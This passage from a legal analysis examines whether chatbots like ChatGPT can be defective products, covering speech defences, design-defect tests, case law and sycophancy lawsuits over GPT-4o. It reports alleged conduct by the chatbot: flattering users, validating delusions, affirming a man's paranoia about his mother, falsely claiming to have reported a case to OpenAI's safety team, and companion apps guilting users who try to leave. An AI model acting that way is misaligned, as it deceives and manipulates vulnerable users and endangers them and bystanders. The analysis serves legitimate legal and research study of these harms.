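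The speech defence should be strongest against the allegation that ChatGPT supplied information, particularly if the same facts appear in books or on public websites, and weakest against the allegation that OpenAI ought to have suspended the gunman's account. The second allegation concerns how the company responded to a warning sign, so a judge could rule on it without deciding whether any of ChatGPT's replies were speech.

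### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle the product question by statute. On 16 September 2025, Garcia asked a Senate subcommittee to protect state product liability law and to make clear that the First Amendment does not excuse the exploitation of children through AI products. Two weeks later, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, two senators from that hearing, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim that injured people and federal and state attorneys general could bring. States could keep stronger protections. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. State law still governed the San Francisco dispute over ChatGPT's status on 1 December 2026, and coverage of that dispute gives no sign that the bill has passed.

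At least for claims under the Act, defendants could no longer argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. They could still raise a First Amendment defence, because a statute cannot override the Constitution. Judges would therefore still have to distinguish defective design from protected expression.

Other proposals would limit the states' power over AI. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for a proposal for a single national framework. An executive order cannot by itself abolish a state's tort law, but a federal statute could, depending on its wording. Such moratoriums mainly target rules written specifically for AI, while negligence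 and product liability apply to every business. But in a 2008 case about medical devices, the Supreme Court read a federal ban on additional state "requirements" to cover tort duties as well as state regulations. A similar phrase in a federal AI law could end many chatbot suits unless Congress expressly preserved them.

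## How do courts decide that a design is defective?

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product and rejects the speech defences, the plaintiff still has to show that its design is defective. A badly designed product matches its maker's plans, so courts can't identify the defect by comparing the two, as they could with a cracked bottle. Most American states instead use one of two tests or a mixture. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury decides whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California's courts call risk-benefit, it decides whether the dangers of the design outweigh the benefits. States also disagree about which side has to prove what, and that could decide a close case about a model's character.

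### What an ordinary user expects

California's rules come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), in which the state's Supreme Court held that a design is defective if it fails either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, on a building site. When its load of lumber seemed to tip, he jumped off and a falling piece hit him. His experts testified that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer blamed steep ground and Barker's inexperience, and won at trial. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to look for a design that was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use".

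The expectations test covers any use the maker could reasonably foresee, as well as those it intended. If OpenAI could have foreseen that people would confide in ChatGPT, it could not defeat a claim just by showing that it never meant ChatGPT to act as a therapist.

Plaintiffs like this test because they don't have to call an expert or propose an alternative design. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a California bus passenger thrown from her seat could rely on photographs showing that she had no grab bar within easy reach. The manufacturer cannot defend against such a claim with expert evidence about the design's trade-offs.

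In *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, Baxter (1994) limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety. Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car hit her Camaro and its front wheel collapsed towards her feet. Baxter thought ordinary drivers could not know how a car's frame should behave in that particular collision, so the jury should have weighed only risks and benefits. He let her $1.65 million award stand because both sides had argued the case as a technical one. But he refused to exclude complex products from the consumer expectations test, because its use depends on how the product failed, and even a complex product can fail in ways that anyone would recognise as unsafe.

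A chatbot's complexity therefore does not rule out the consumer expectations test. A plaintiff can argue that everyone expects a chatbot not to encourage a suicidal teenager to die. Expectations about sycophancy in general are vaguer. Few users know how often a model should contradict them over hundreds of messages, or how far training could improve it, so a judge would probably apply the risk-benefit test to a claim about sycophancy. The expectations test works best for a claim about a single shocking reply, but such a claim also looks most like an attack on content, which the mushroom-book case protects.

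Under Justice Tobriner's reasoning, the public's low expectations of a dangerous product do not reduce its maker's responsibility in California. Even if people come to expect flattery from chatbots, a plaintiff can still argue that the risks of that flattery outweigh its benefits.

### Weighing risks against benefits

Tobriner listed five factors for the jury to weigh, and allowed for others:

- how serious the danger is
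- how likely it is
- whether a safer alternative is feasible
- what the alternative would cost
- what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users

The plaintiff first has to show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Tobriner shifted the burden because most of the relevant evidence concerns technical matters that the manufacturer knows best. This reasoning also applies to language models, since outsiders cannot see the rewards used in training or the versions the company discarded. If the evidence about a trade-off is evenly balanced, a California jury should find against the company on that point.

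The Third Restatement, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, is less favourable to plaintiffs. It binds a state's courts only if the state adopts it. It requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff need not show an alternative if the design is so dangerous and has so little use that no reasonable, informed person would choose it. A general-purpose chatbot is too useful to too many people to fit that exception.

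Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Restatement's rule in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (Pariente, 2015). William Aubin had developed a fatal cancer after breathing asbestos dust, and an appeals court had applied the Restatement and overturned his verdict. The Supreme Court restored his $6.6 million judgment and kept the consumer-expectations test. Pariente objected that the Restatement could make strict liability harder to prove than negligence, although courts had created strict liability to help injured consumers. She added that manufacturers play a central part in creating consumers' expectations. By that reasoning, a company's publicity describing its chatbot as safe or caring could be evidence of what users expected.

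Florida law is less settled than *Aubin* suggests. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) reported that a Florida appeals court had since approved a jury instruction containing only the risk-utility test in a case about a complex medical device. OpenAI could cite that decision in *Joshi*, the Florida State University case, and argue that a language model is at least as complex. The plaintiff could answer that doctors choose medical devices, but anyone can open ChatGPT. She would be wise to offer an alternative design even if Florida does not require one, because jurors will want to know what OpenAI should have done differently.

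### The same facts as negligence

In a negligence claim, the jury judges the company's conduct instead of the product alone. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), the California Supreme Court described reasonable care in design as a balance. On one side are the likelihood and gravity of the harm, and on the other is the burden of the precaution that would avoid it. Judge Learned Hand had put the same idea into algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

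B < P × L

If a precaution removes only part of a risk, P should include only the part that it removes.

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, and its tendency to agree with them contributes to 100 serious injuries a year, with an average loss of $5 million. A change to training would prevent 60 of those injuries, so P is 60 in 100 million and P × L is $3 per user. The change would cost $20 million a year in training and testing. It would also make the chatbot more hesitant, which would reduce its value to 80 million users by $3 a year each. The total burden is $260 million, or $2.60 per user. Since that is less than $3, leaving the change out is careless.

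The result depends heavily on the estimate of lost usefulness. If the loss were worth $4 to each affected user, the burden would rise to $3.40 per user and the company would not be careless. Neither side could measure the loss to the nearest dollar, and judges do not normally ask jurors to do this arithmetic. The formula is more useful for showing what the two sides need to argue about.

One such argument is about whether a narrower precaution would work. Suppose the company could change only the replies in conversations that show signs of delusion or crisis, which would prevent 40 of the 60 injuries and affect only 2 million of the 80 million users. The burden would fall to $26 million a year, against $200 million in avoided losses, so there would be a very strong case that the company was careless if it didn't make the change. But a company that had already made it could reasonably refuse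 the broader change, which would prevent only 20 more injuries, worth $100 million, and make the chatbot less useful to the other 78 million users, a loss of $234 million.

The parties would also dispute what belongs in B. If users enjoy flattery, losing it is arguably a drawback for them, though a jury might give little weight to a pleasure that works against the user's own interests. A company might also lose revenue if people spent less time with a franker chatbot. Tobriner's factors include the cost of the improved design and its drawbacks for the consumer, but he did not mention the maker's lost sales.

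The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when the company underestimated the danger. Suppose careful tests before release had suggested the broad change would prevent only 10 injuries a year. The expected saving would have been $50 million, well below the burden, so the company would not have been negligent in leaving the change out. Under *Barker*, a jury can use hindsight and count all 60 injuries.

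A recent opinion from the same court may help defendants resist the use of hindsight. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) wrote that courts evaluate defect claims on the scientific evidence available when the maker distributed the product. He cited a failure-to-warn case for this and did not overrule *Barker*, so the hindsight rule probably still applies to design defect claims.

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff also bears the burden of proof throughout, and in California a plaintiff suing a manufacturer for negligence must ordinarily still prove a defect.

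### What is the design of a chatbot?

A jury can look at the parts of a loader, but the central part of a chatbot is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The company then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It may also add filters that block some messages or replies, and a memory of earlier conversations. Users encounter all of these together.

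Plaintiffs can claim that the whole chatbot is defective or only one part of it, such as its memory or its weights. A claim about memory is easier to explain and test because the company can switch memory off without changing the weights. A claim about the weights covers more of the model's character, but the company can reply that its system prompt or filters corrected the problem. That reply is fair only if they worked in long conversations like the plaintiff's, and tests on single questions are poor evidence of that.

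A model's replies also vary from run to run, because the software usually picks each next word partly at random. Two users can send the same message and receive different advice from the same weights, so the difference doesn't mean that either has a faulty copy. The design is better understood as a set of tendencies, and the evidence for a defect as the rate of bad replies. Even a low rate can matter. If a model gave a dangerous reply to one message in 10,000 (another invented figure), a user who sent 1,000 messages would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of receiving at least one. That calculation assumes that replies are independent, but each reply depends partly on the earlier conversation, so one bad reply can make the next more likely.

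A plaintiff might try to avoid risk-benefit balancing by calling sycophancy a manufacturing defect, because it departs from OpenAI's Model Spec. This argument is probably wrong, because every copy of the model has the same tendency, while Tobriner's examples of manufacturing defects were isolated failures, such as one exploding soda bottle in ten thousand.

Because all users share one set of weights, a change that protects one user affects all the others. A novelist may want the model to stay in role as a dark character, while a user with delusions needs it to drop the role. Tobriner discussed a similar problem in a case about a car whose fuel tank exploded in a collision. Moving the tank might have prevented that accident but created a greater risk in more common ones. Similarly, training a model to disagree more often could make it colder towards a grieving user or more likely to reject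 a true but surprising statement. A company that defends its design by citing such a trade-off should have to show that it measured the trade-off, particularly in California, where the company bears the burden of proof. It should also have to explain why it could not vary the system prompt or filters for different users.

Finally, a chatbot's design can change while someone is using it. Companies may update a model every month, sometimes under the same name, so a conversation that lasts half a year can span several versions. The Restatement judges a product as of the time of sale or distribution, which suits a loader because its design is fixed when it leaves the factory. For a chatbot, it makes more sense to judge the design as of the time the company served each reply. A plaintiff would then have to match the harmful messages to the version that produced them, because a defect in one version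 would not prove a defect in another.

### What can serve as an alternative?

An earlier version of the same model is the easiest alternative design to prove feasible, because the company has already sold it. OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model too sycophantic. A company sued over a newer version can still argue that the older one was worse in other ways, perhaps because it made more factual mistakes or gave poorer medical information.

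A rival's model shows what another developer achieved, but the comparison is less exact. In Soule v. General Motors, the plaintiff's experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame limited how far a loose wheel could travel. General Motors answered that the Mustang's frame did not suit the Camaro's overall design and was not clearly safer in every collision. An AI company could make a similar argument about a competing model that flatters users less but refuses more requests. The plaintiff would also have to show that the safer trait did not depend on some other difference, such as a smaller range of abilities.

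A different reward signal, such as one that gives less weight to users' approval, would most directly address the alleged cause of sycophancy, but it is also the hardest alternative to test. Someone would have to retrain the model and measure everything else that changed, which few plaintiffs could do without the company's weights, data and computing power. That difficulty could defeat a claim under the Restatement, but under *Barker* it falls largely on the company once the plaintiff has shown that the existing design caused the injury. A revised system prompt is much easier to test, since an expert with access to the old weights could run the same conversations under both sets of instructions.

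### Holding back a safer version

A lab may also have a safer model that it has not released. California's Supreme Court considered a similar situation on 3 August 2026, in a case about TDF, an HIV drug sold by Gilead Sciences. The plaintiffs alleged that TDF had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth, but they accepted that it was not defective. They complained that Gilead had a safer HIV drug, TAF, and stopped developing it in 2004 to protect sales of TDF. Gilead replied that its early results did not show that TAF was better. TAF reached the market in 2015.

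Gilead won, with one of the seven justices dissenting. Groban held that a drug maker owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one. He thought Gilead's early trial, which gave TAF to 20 people and lasted two weeks, was too small and too short to establish that the drug was safer. Whether an earlier launch would have helped the plaintiffs also depended on further trials, regulators and doctors. He feared that liability would discourage companies from studying backup drugs, because the results might later appear in a lawsuit.

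Groban doubted that a manufacturer could ever be negligent over a product with no defect, but he left the general question open. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero would have barred such claims in every industry. Justice Leondra Kruger, joined by two other justices, also wrote that precedent limits negligence claims to defective products, though she was willing to assume an exception for the sake of argument. In dissent, Justice Kelli Evans argued that the ordinary duty of care should apply when a company knows that another of its drugs is significantly safer and just as effective.

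The decision gives an AI lab little protection in the current lawsuits, because the plaintiffs allege that the released model was defective. Groban confirmed that a plaintiff can still prove negligent design by pointing to an alternative whose benefits outweighed the burden of adopting it. A safer model on the lab's servers could qualify.

*Gilead* matters more if a jury finds the released model acceptable and the plaintiff argues only that the lab should have launched the safer one sooner. Groban did not decide that question for other industries, but he seemed sceptical. He worried that car makers might be sued for not introducing automatic braking earlier, even if their existing cars were reasonably safe.

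Some of his reasons apply less well to AI. Chatbots do not go through anything like the clinical trials the Food and Drug Administration requires, and no doctor chooses between two models for the user. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the ruling depends heavily on TAF having had neither large-scale human testing nor approval. Groban himself contrasted the case with a duty to sell a safer drug that was already developed and approved. An experimental model with a good score on one sycophancy test is much like TAF in 2004. A plaintiff would have a better argument if a finished model had passed all the lab's release tests and the lab held it back only to protect sales. A lab might have a good reason to wait, though, because a model that flatters less may also be more capable of helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

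OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is a service could weaken its use of *Gilead*, because the defect requirement comes from product law. If Judge Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the plaintiffs could argue that the requirement does not apply and rely on the general duty of care in California's Civil Code. OpenAI would then need another reason to limit that duty, such as the foreseeability and policy factors that Groban used for drugs.

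## Can sycophancy be a design defect?

The lawsuits that rely most on sycophancy concern people who became delusional while using GPT-4o. The plaintiffs argue that a person with a growing false belief needs to hear some doubt, and that OpenAI had trained its chatbot to agree. *Brooks*, *Irwin*, and the two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, turn this argument into a product defect claim. No judge has yet decided whether sycophancy is a defect, and the accounts of the users' conversations are still allegations.

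### The delusion cases

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for about two years when he asked it to explain pi in May 2025. His amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, describes what followed. He developed a theory that numbers "emerge" over time, which ChatGPT called revolutionary and later said could break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, the reply began "Not even remotely crazy". At ChatGPT's urging, he warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He stopped believing in the theory only after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

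The complaint alleges that OpenAI engineered its chatbots to "mirror, agree with, or affirm a user's statements or beliefs" to win trust and keep people talking. It also blames ChatGPT's memory and human-like language. But the formal design-defect claim lists only conflicting instructions to the model, the lack of a way to end dangerous conversations, and features that maximise engagement, and doesn't mention sycophancy. The claim also refers to Brooks as "her" and to the loss of an apartment that appears nowhere else in his story, which suggests that the lawyers reused text written for another client. They will have to explain more precisely how sycophancy makes the design defective before a jury hears the case.

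Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, makes similar allegations in Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*. He began discussing physics with ChatGPT in April 2025, and by 18 May he believed he had discovered how to travel faster than light. ChatGPT told him his paper held up "shockingly well". He had been sending 10 to 20 messages a day about work, but sent 1,460 over two days in late May. He later spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. In the complaint, he blames ChatGPT's "orientation toward sycophancy" and a memory feature that let it mix praise for the theory with details of his breakup and weight loss.

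Both complaints quote ChatGPT admitting fault afterwards. These admissions are poor evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user will also tend to agree when the user accuses it. Brooks himself alleges that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported his case to OpenAI's safety team.

Soelberg's mental health had been declining since 2018, before he used ChatGPT. First County Bank, which represents his mother's estate, alleges that OpenAI distributed "a defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother", WRGA News reports. The estate blames design decisions in GPT-4o that allowed and sometimes amplified false beliefs, according to Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025). In one example from the complaint, reported by Courthouse News, Soelberg thought that his mother and her friend had tried to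 poison him, and ChatGPT allegedly expanded the delusion by describing this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

In *Lyons*, the son's estate says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, also blames ChatGPT's ability to build on earlier conversations and its failure to respond to signs of mental illness. The firm quotes an exchange in which Soelberg wrote that he had resisted ChatGPT's repeated claims that he was a genius, and ChatGPT credited him with "Divine Cognition". The complaint describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", a phrase OpenAI may quote because it suggests that he was already vulnerable.

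### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All four cases draw on an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had tried to make the default personality more intuitive but "focused too much on short-term feedback", and that the model's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which score whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The update added fresher data, changes to memory and a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in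 check".

Training can favour flattery even if nobody asked for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90 per cent of the reward and approval for 10, the candid reply earns the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.63. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.64.

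Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each model, and some had said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although others were more concerned about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

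By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch.

Press reports suggest that the warnings were earlier and stronger than OpenAI's accounts imply. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes puzzling emails that Sam Altman and other leaders received in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also raised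 concerns about the spring model, but lost the argument when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and the plaintiffs would need testimony from some of them or documents that record the same objections.

### Why the dates matter

The sycophantic update was in use for only about five days, and most of the conversations in these lawsuits took place later. Brooks's began in May, after OpenAI rolled the update back. Irwin's may have overlapped with the update in April, but his crisis began around 18 May. Soelberg and his mother died in early August, after he had talked to ChatGPT for months. Brooks and Irwin allege that the "purported rollback" did not help them. They therefore have to prove that GPT-4o was defective even without the update.

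The late dates help the plaintiffs show what OpenAI knew. In its post of 2 May, the company wrote that the update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and linked this behaviour to mental health and emotional over-reliance. Brooks was asking whether his theory was real two weeks after that post, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee those risks by then. Researchers had also published evidence of sycophancy in chatbots in 2023, before GPT-4o existed.

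The same dates make it harder for Brooks to show that a safer alternative design existed. Someone injured during the five days could point to the previous version as a safer one that OpenAI already had. Brooks cannot, because he is suing over the restored version or something close to it. The rollback still helps him show that OpenAI could change the trait. The company altered the system prompt overnight, and its explanation of the reward signals identifies something it could adjust in the next round of training.

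OpenAI can answer that undoing one bad update is easier than removing sycophancy altogether. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted changes might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require larger changes to how developers build and train models. However, a plaintiff only has to show that an improvement was feasible.

OpenAI describes the sycophancy as a mistake, while the plaintiffs describe it as a plan to keep vulnerable people talking. This difference matters mainly for punitive damages. Eight state attorneys general also treat sycophancy as evidence of manipulation, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Their suits mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety, so they can cite sycophancy without proving that it is a design defect or that it injured a particular person.

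### Measuring sycophancy

The simplest tests for sycophancy hold a question constant and change what the user seems to want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used several in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked a model to comment on an argument, then asked again after adding that the user liked or disliked it. They measured sycophancy by how much more the model praised the argument when the user liked it. In another test, they asked whether the model was sure of a correct answer and counted how often it abandoned that answer. All five AI assistants they studied were sycophantic.

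These tests work well if there is a right answer or a clear comparison. They can miss a reply that contains no factual error but accepts a user's premise too easily. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three conditions for such cases. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model must shift towards it, and that shift must make the reply less honest or careful, for example by omitting a correction, expressing false certainty or failing to examine the premise. Warmth and justified agreement therefore do not count as sycophancy.

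Under this rule, a reply that tells Brooks he is "not delusional" without checking his mathematics is sycophantic, but one that comforts him when his brother doubts him is not. The rule is promising but new, and has been tried on only 48 examples. People applying it could also disagree about how much doubt a reply should express.

The Brooks complaint uses an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He ran OpenAI's own classifiers (programs that label text) on more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages in one conversation. They flagged 83 per cent for excessive validation, 86 per cent for unwavering agreement and 91 per cent for affirming that Brooks was unique. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have looked for such behaviour, but weaker evidence of a defect, because the rates varied between conversations and the complaint gives no comparable figures for ordinary users.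 A jury also cannot tell from a label for agreement whether the user was right.

### Effects on users

Controlled experiments can test whether sycophancy changes what people think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

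The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In the first, people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or a more critical one. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set to be sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot in the second experiment made people rate themselves as about 25 per cent more in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

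Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), a study of 3,285 participants. Short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, which matters legally because users cannot easily protect themselves from a bias they do not notice.

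Both studies measured changes in ordinary people's opinions or intentions after brief contact with a chatbot. They support the claim that agreement from a chatbot can make someone surer of a view they already hold, but neither shows that sycophancy causes psychosis.

Brooks's lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project attribute a finding to "OpenAI's own research", but their wording nearly matches the abstract of a study by Cheng and colleagues, who worked at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, not OpenAI. They published it in October 2025, months after Brooks's conversations ended. The study is useful evidence about sycophancy's effects, but it cannot show what OpenAI knew in May.

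### How other models compared

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, compares the model with the version of GPT-4o then in use. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. These figures help the plaintiffs more than the rollback does, because they show that OpenAI could make a model less sycophantic than the GPT-4o it had rolled back to. But GPT-5 came out after the injuries in all four cases, so the plaintiffs also need evidence that OpenAI could have done this sooner.

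OpenAI's o3 model may be a better alternative, since the company had released it in April 2025. Anthropic tested several of its own and OpenAI's models with simulated users that summer, and reported that all except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI could object that o3 was slower, cost more to run, and was trained for a different purpose. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI did not have to replace GPT-4o for everyone, because it could have used parts of o3's training or sent only some conversations to o3.

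Competing models are a less convincing comparison. Gemini's sceptical answer to Brooks came in a fresh conversation, without weeks of enthusiasm behind it. When The New York Times had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 continue his ChatGPT conversation from various points, both replied much as ChatGPT had, which suggests that the length of a conversation matters as much as the model. OpenAI could use this result to argue that no company had solved the problem, but a design can be defective even if the whole industry uses it.

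The published scores also call for caution because a test built from short exchanges may miss what happens after 300 hours of conversation. The Brooks complaint quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

### Applying the defect tests

Brooks's repeated direct questions are his best facts under California's consumer expectations test. Ordinary users know that chatbots make mistakes, and many would forgive a flattering remark about a theory. They would probably not expect a chatbot to reassure someone for three weeks that he was sane and had broken the world's encryption. His complaint instead pleads that consumers expect a chatbot not to become a trusted confidant and then give false financial instructions, which fits his case less well.

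The expectation is even clearer in the Adams case. Nobody needs expert evidence to think that a chatbot should not confirm a paranoid man's belief that his mother is trying to kill him. Adams, the mother, was not the user, but California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* in 1969. Both estates would be safer if they also showed how often GPT-4o agreed with delusional users, so that their claims do not look like attacks on the content of a few replies.

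Under the risk-benefit test, psychosis and death are grave harms, but their likelihood is much less certain. The GPT-5 results suggest that a less sycophantic design was feasible. Its drawbacks would include the expense of retraining and testing, and any loss of quality elsewhere. OpenAI would bear the burden of proof on that trade-off.

The evidence supports a stronger alternative design than the one in the Brooks complaint. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have stopped delusional conversations because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and lyrics. But a delusion is harder to recognise than a request for lyrics, because a delusion about physics can begin as an ordinary question about pi. Changing the reward signals would address the alleged defect more directly, without requiring the software to diagnose anyone.

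OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is probably the most damaging fact in a negligence claim against it. Such a test costs little compared with training a model, and staff had already discussed the risk. But the plaintiffs must still connect the missing test to the version they used. A test in early April might only have stopped the update that OpenAI soon withdrew. Any tests that OpenAI ran on the restored version in May, and what it decided to do about the results, would be more useful evidence.

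### OpenAI's possible answers

OpenAI can argue that people want agreement and that agreement is often right. Some users liked GPT-4o's manner enough to protest when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, and Altman called the sudden withdrawal of older models a mistake. A jury could reasonably count the appeal of that manner as a benefit. The argument would be less persuasive for agreement with false beliefs, because the experiments suggest that people like sycophantic replies without fully recognising the bias. Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in a fragile user.

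A better defence is that no scientific standard sets the rate at which warmth becomes sycophancy. Companies also use different tests, so a score of 0.145 has no legal meaning by itself. But the risk-benefit test compares designs and does not require an official limit. If two versions of a model are equally accurate and supportive, and one endorses far fewer false beliefs, the plaintiff can argue for that version without saying exactly how much sycophancy is acceptable. The defence is strongest when the safer version is also colder or less helpful.

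TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) reported that OpenAI has also moved to newer models designed to reduce sycophancy. A better score in 2026 does not settle whether GPT-4o was defective in May 2025, and it may not reach the jury in every case. In *Lyons*, a federal rule generally bars evidence of later improvements to prove a defect, unless OpenAI disputes that they were feasible. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's similar rule does not apply to strict liability. The rollback came before the injuries in all four cases, so neither rule should exclude it.

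Finally, OpenAI can point out that hundreds of millions of people used the same model and very few became delusional. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. That count includes only the cases reporters could find. The Brooks complaint instead cites OpenAI's own estimate from October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency. But many of those users would have been ill anyway, so neither number measures how often sycophancy caused harm.

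A low rate of injury does not defeat a design claim if the injuries are serious, though it favours changing only how the chatbot handles risky conversations over making it colder with everyone. The count of injuries should also include people other than users. In a suit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed because it worsened the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Like Adams, she could not have protected herself by using the chatbot more carefully.

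## Can emotional mirroring and a human-like manner be a design defect?

Sycophancy supports a user's false beliefs about the world, while mirroring emotion or claiming to love the user encourages the false belief that the chatbot has feelings and that the user matters to it. Plaintiffs argue that this belief makes people dependent and draws them away from family and friends. The plaintiffs in *Garcia* and *Gavalas* rely on this argument most heavily. Experiments support part of it, since a warmer model increases attachment. But researchers have also found benefits, and memory, which a court could easily treat as a design feature, has shown little effect on attachment.

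### Features of the model and features of the app

In her Senate testimony, Garcia blamed nearly the same features that the California plaintiffs blamed in their petition, and added that chatbots constantly mirror children's emotions. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* is a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o promised to be with him "forever and always". He blames a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default, and replies that ended with an invitation to keep talking.

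These features come from different parts of the product.

| Feature | Where it mainly comes from | How a company could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored emotion | Post-training | Retrain the model or revise the system prompt |
| Claims to feel or love | Post-training, plus the character's description in a companion app | Retrain, or forbid such claims in the instructions |
| Questions that prolong a conversation | Post-training, sometimes the system prompt | Reward replies that let a conversation end |
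| Memory | App software that saves details and supplies them to the model later | Turn it off, or ask users to opt in |
| Constant availability | The app | Add breaks or time limits |

As with social media, courts will probably accept the app's features as design more readily than the model's declarations of love.

Replies that discourage a user from leaving are easier to present as a product function. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to a goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or the fear of missing out. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. A plaintiff could describe the defect as the way the chatbot responds when a user tries to leave, whatever words it uses.

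Chatbot memory is hard to challenge as a design defect. Lines alleges that OpenAI used his stored history to keep him attached, and also that the same history should have alerted the company to his decline. Both could be true, but OpenAI can answer that a chatbot with no memory would have been less likely to detect that he was becoming ill, so turning memory off is not clearly the safer design.

### The allegations in Garcia

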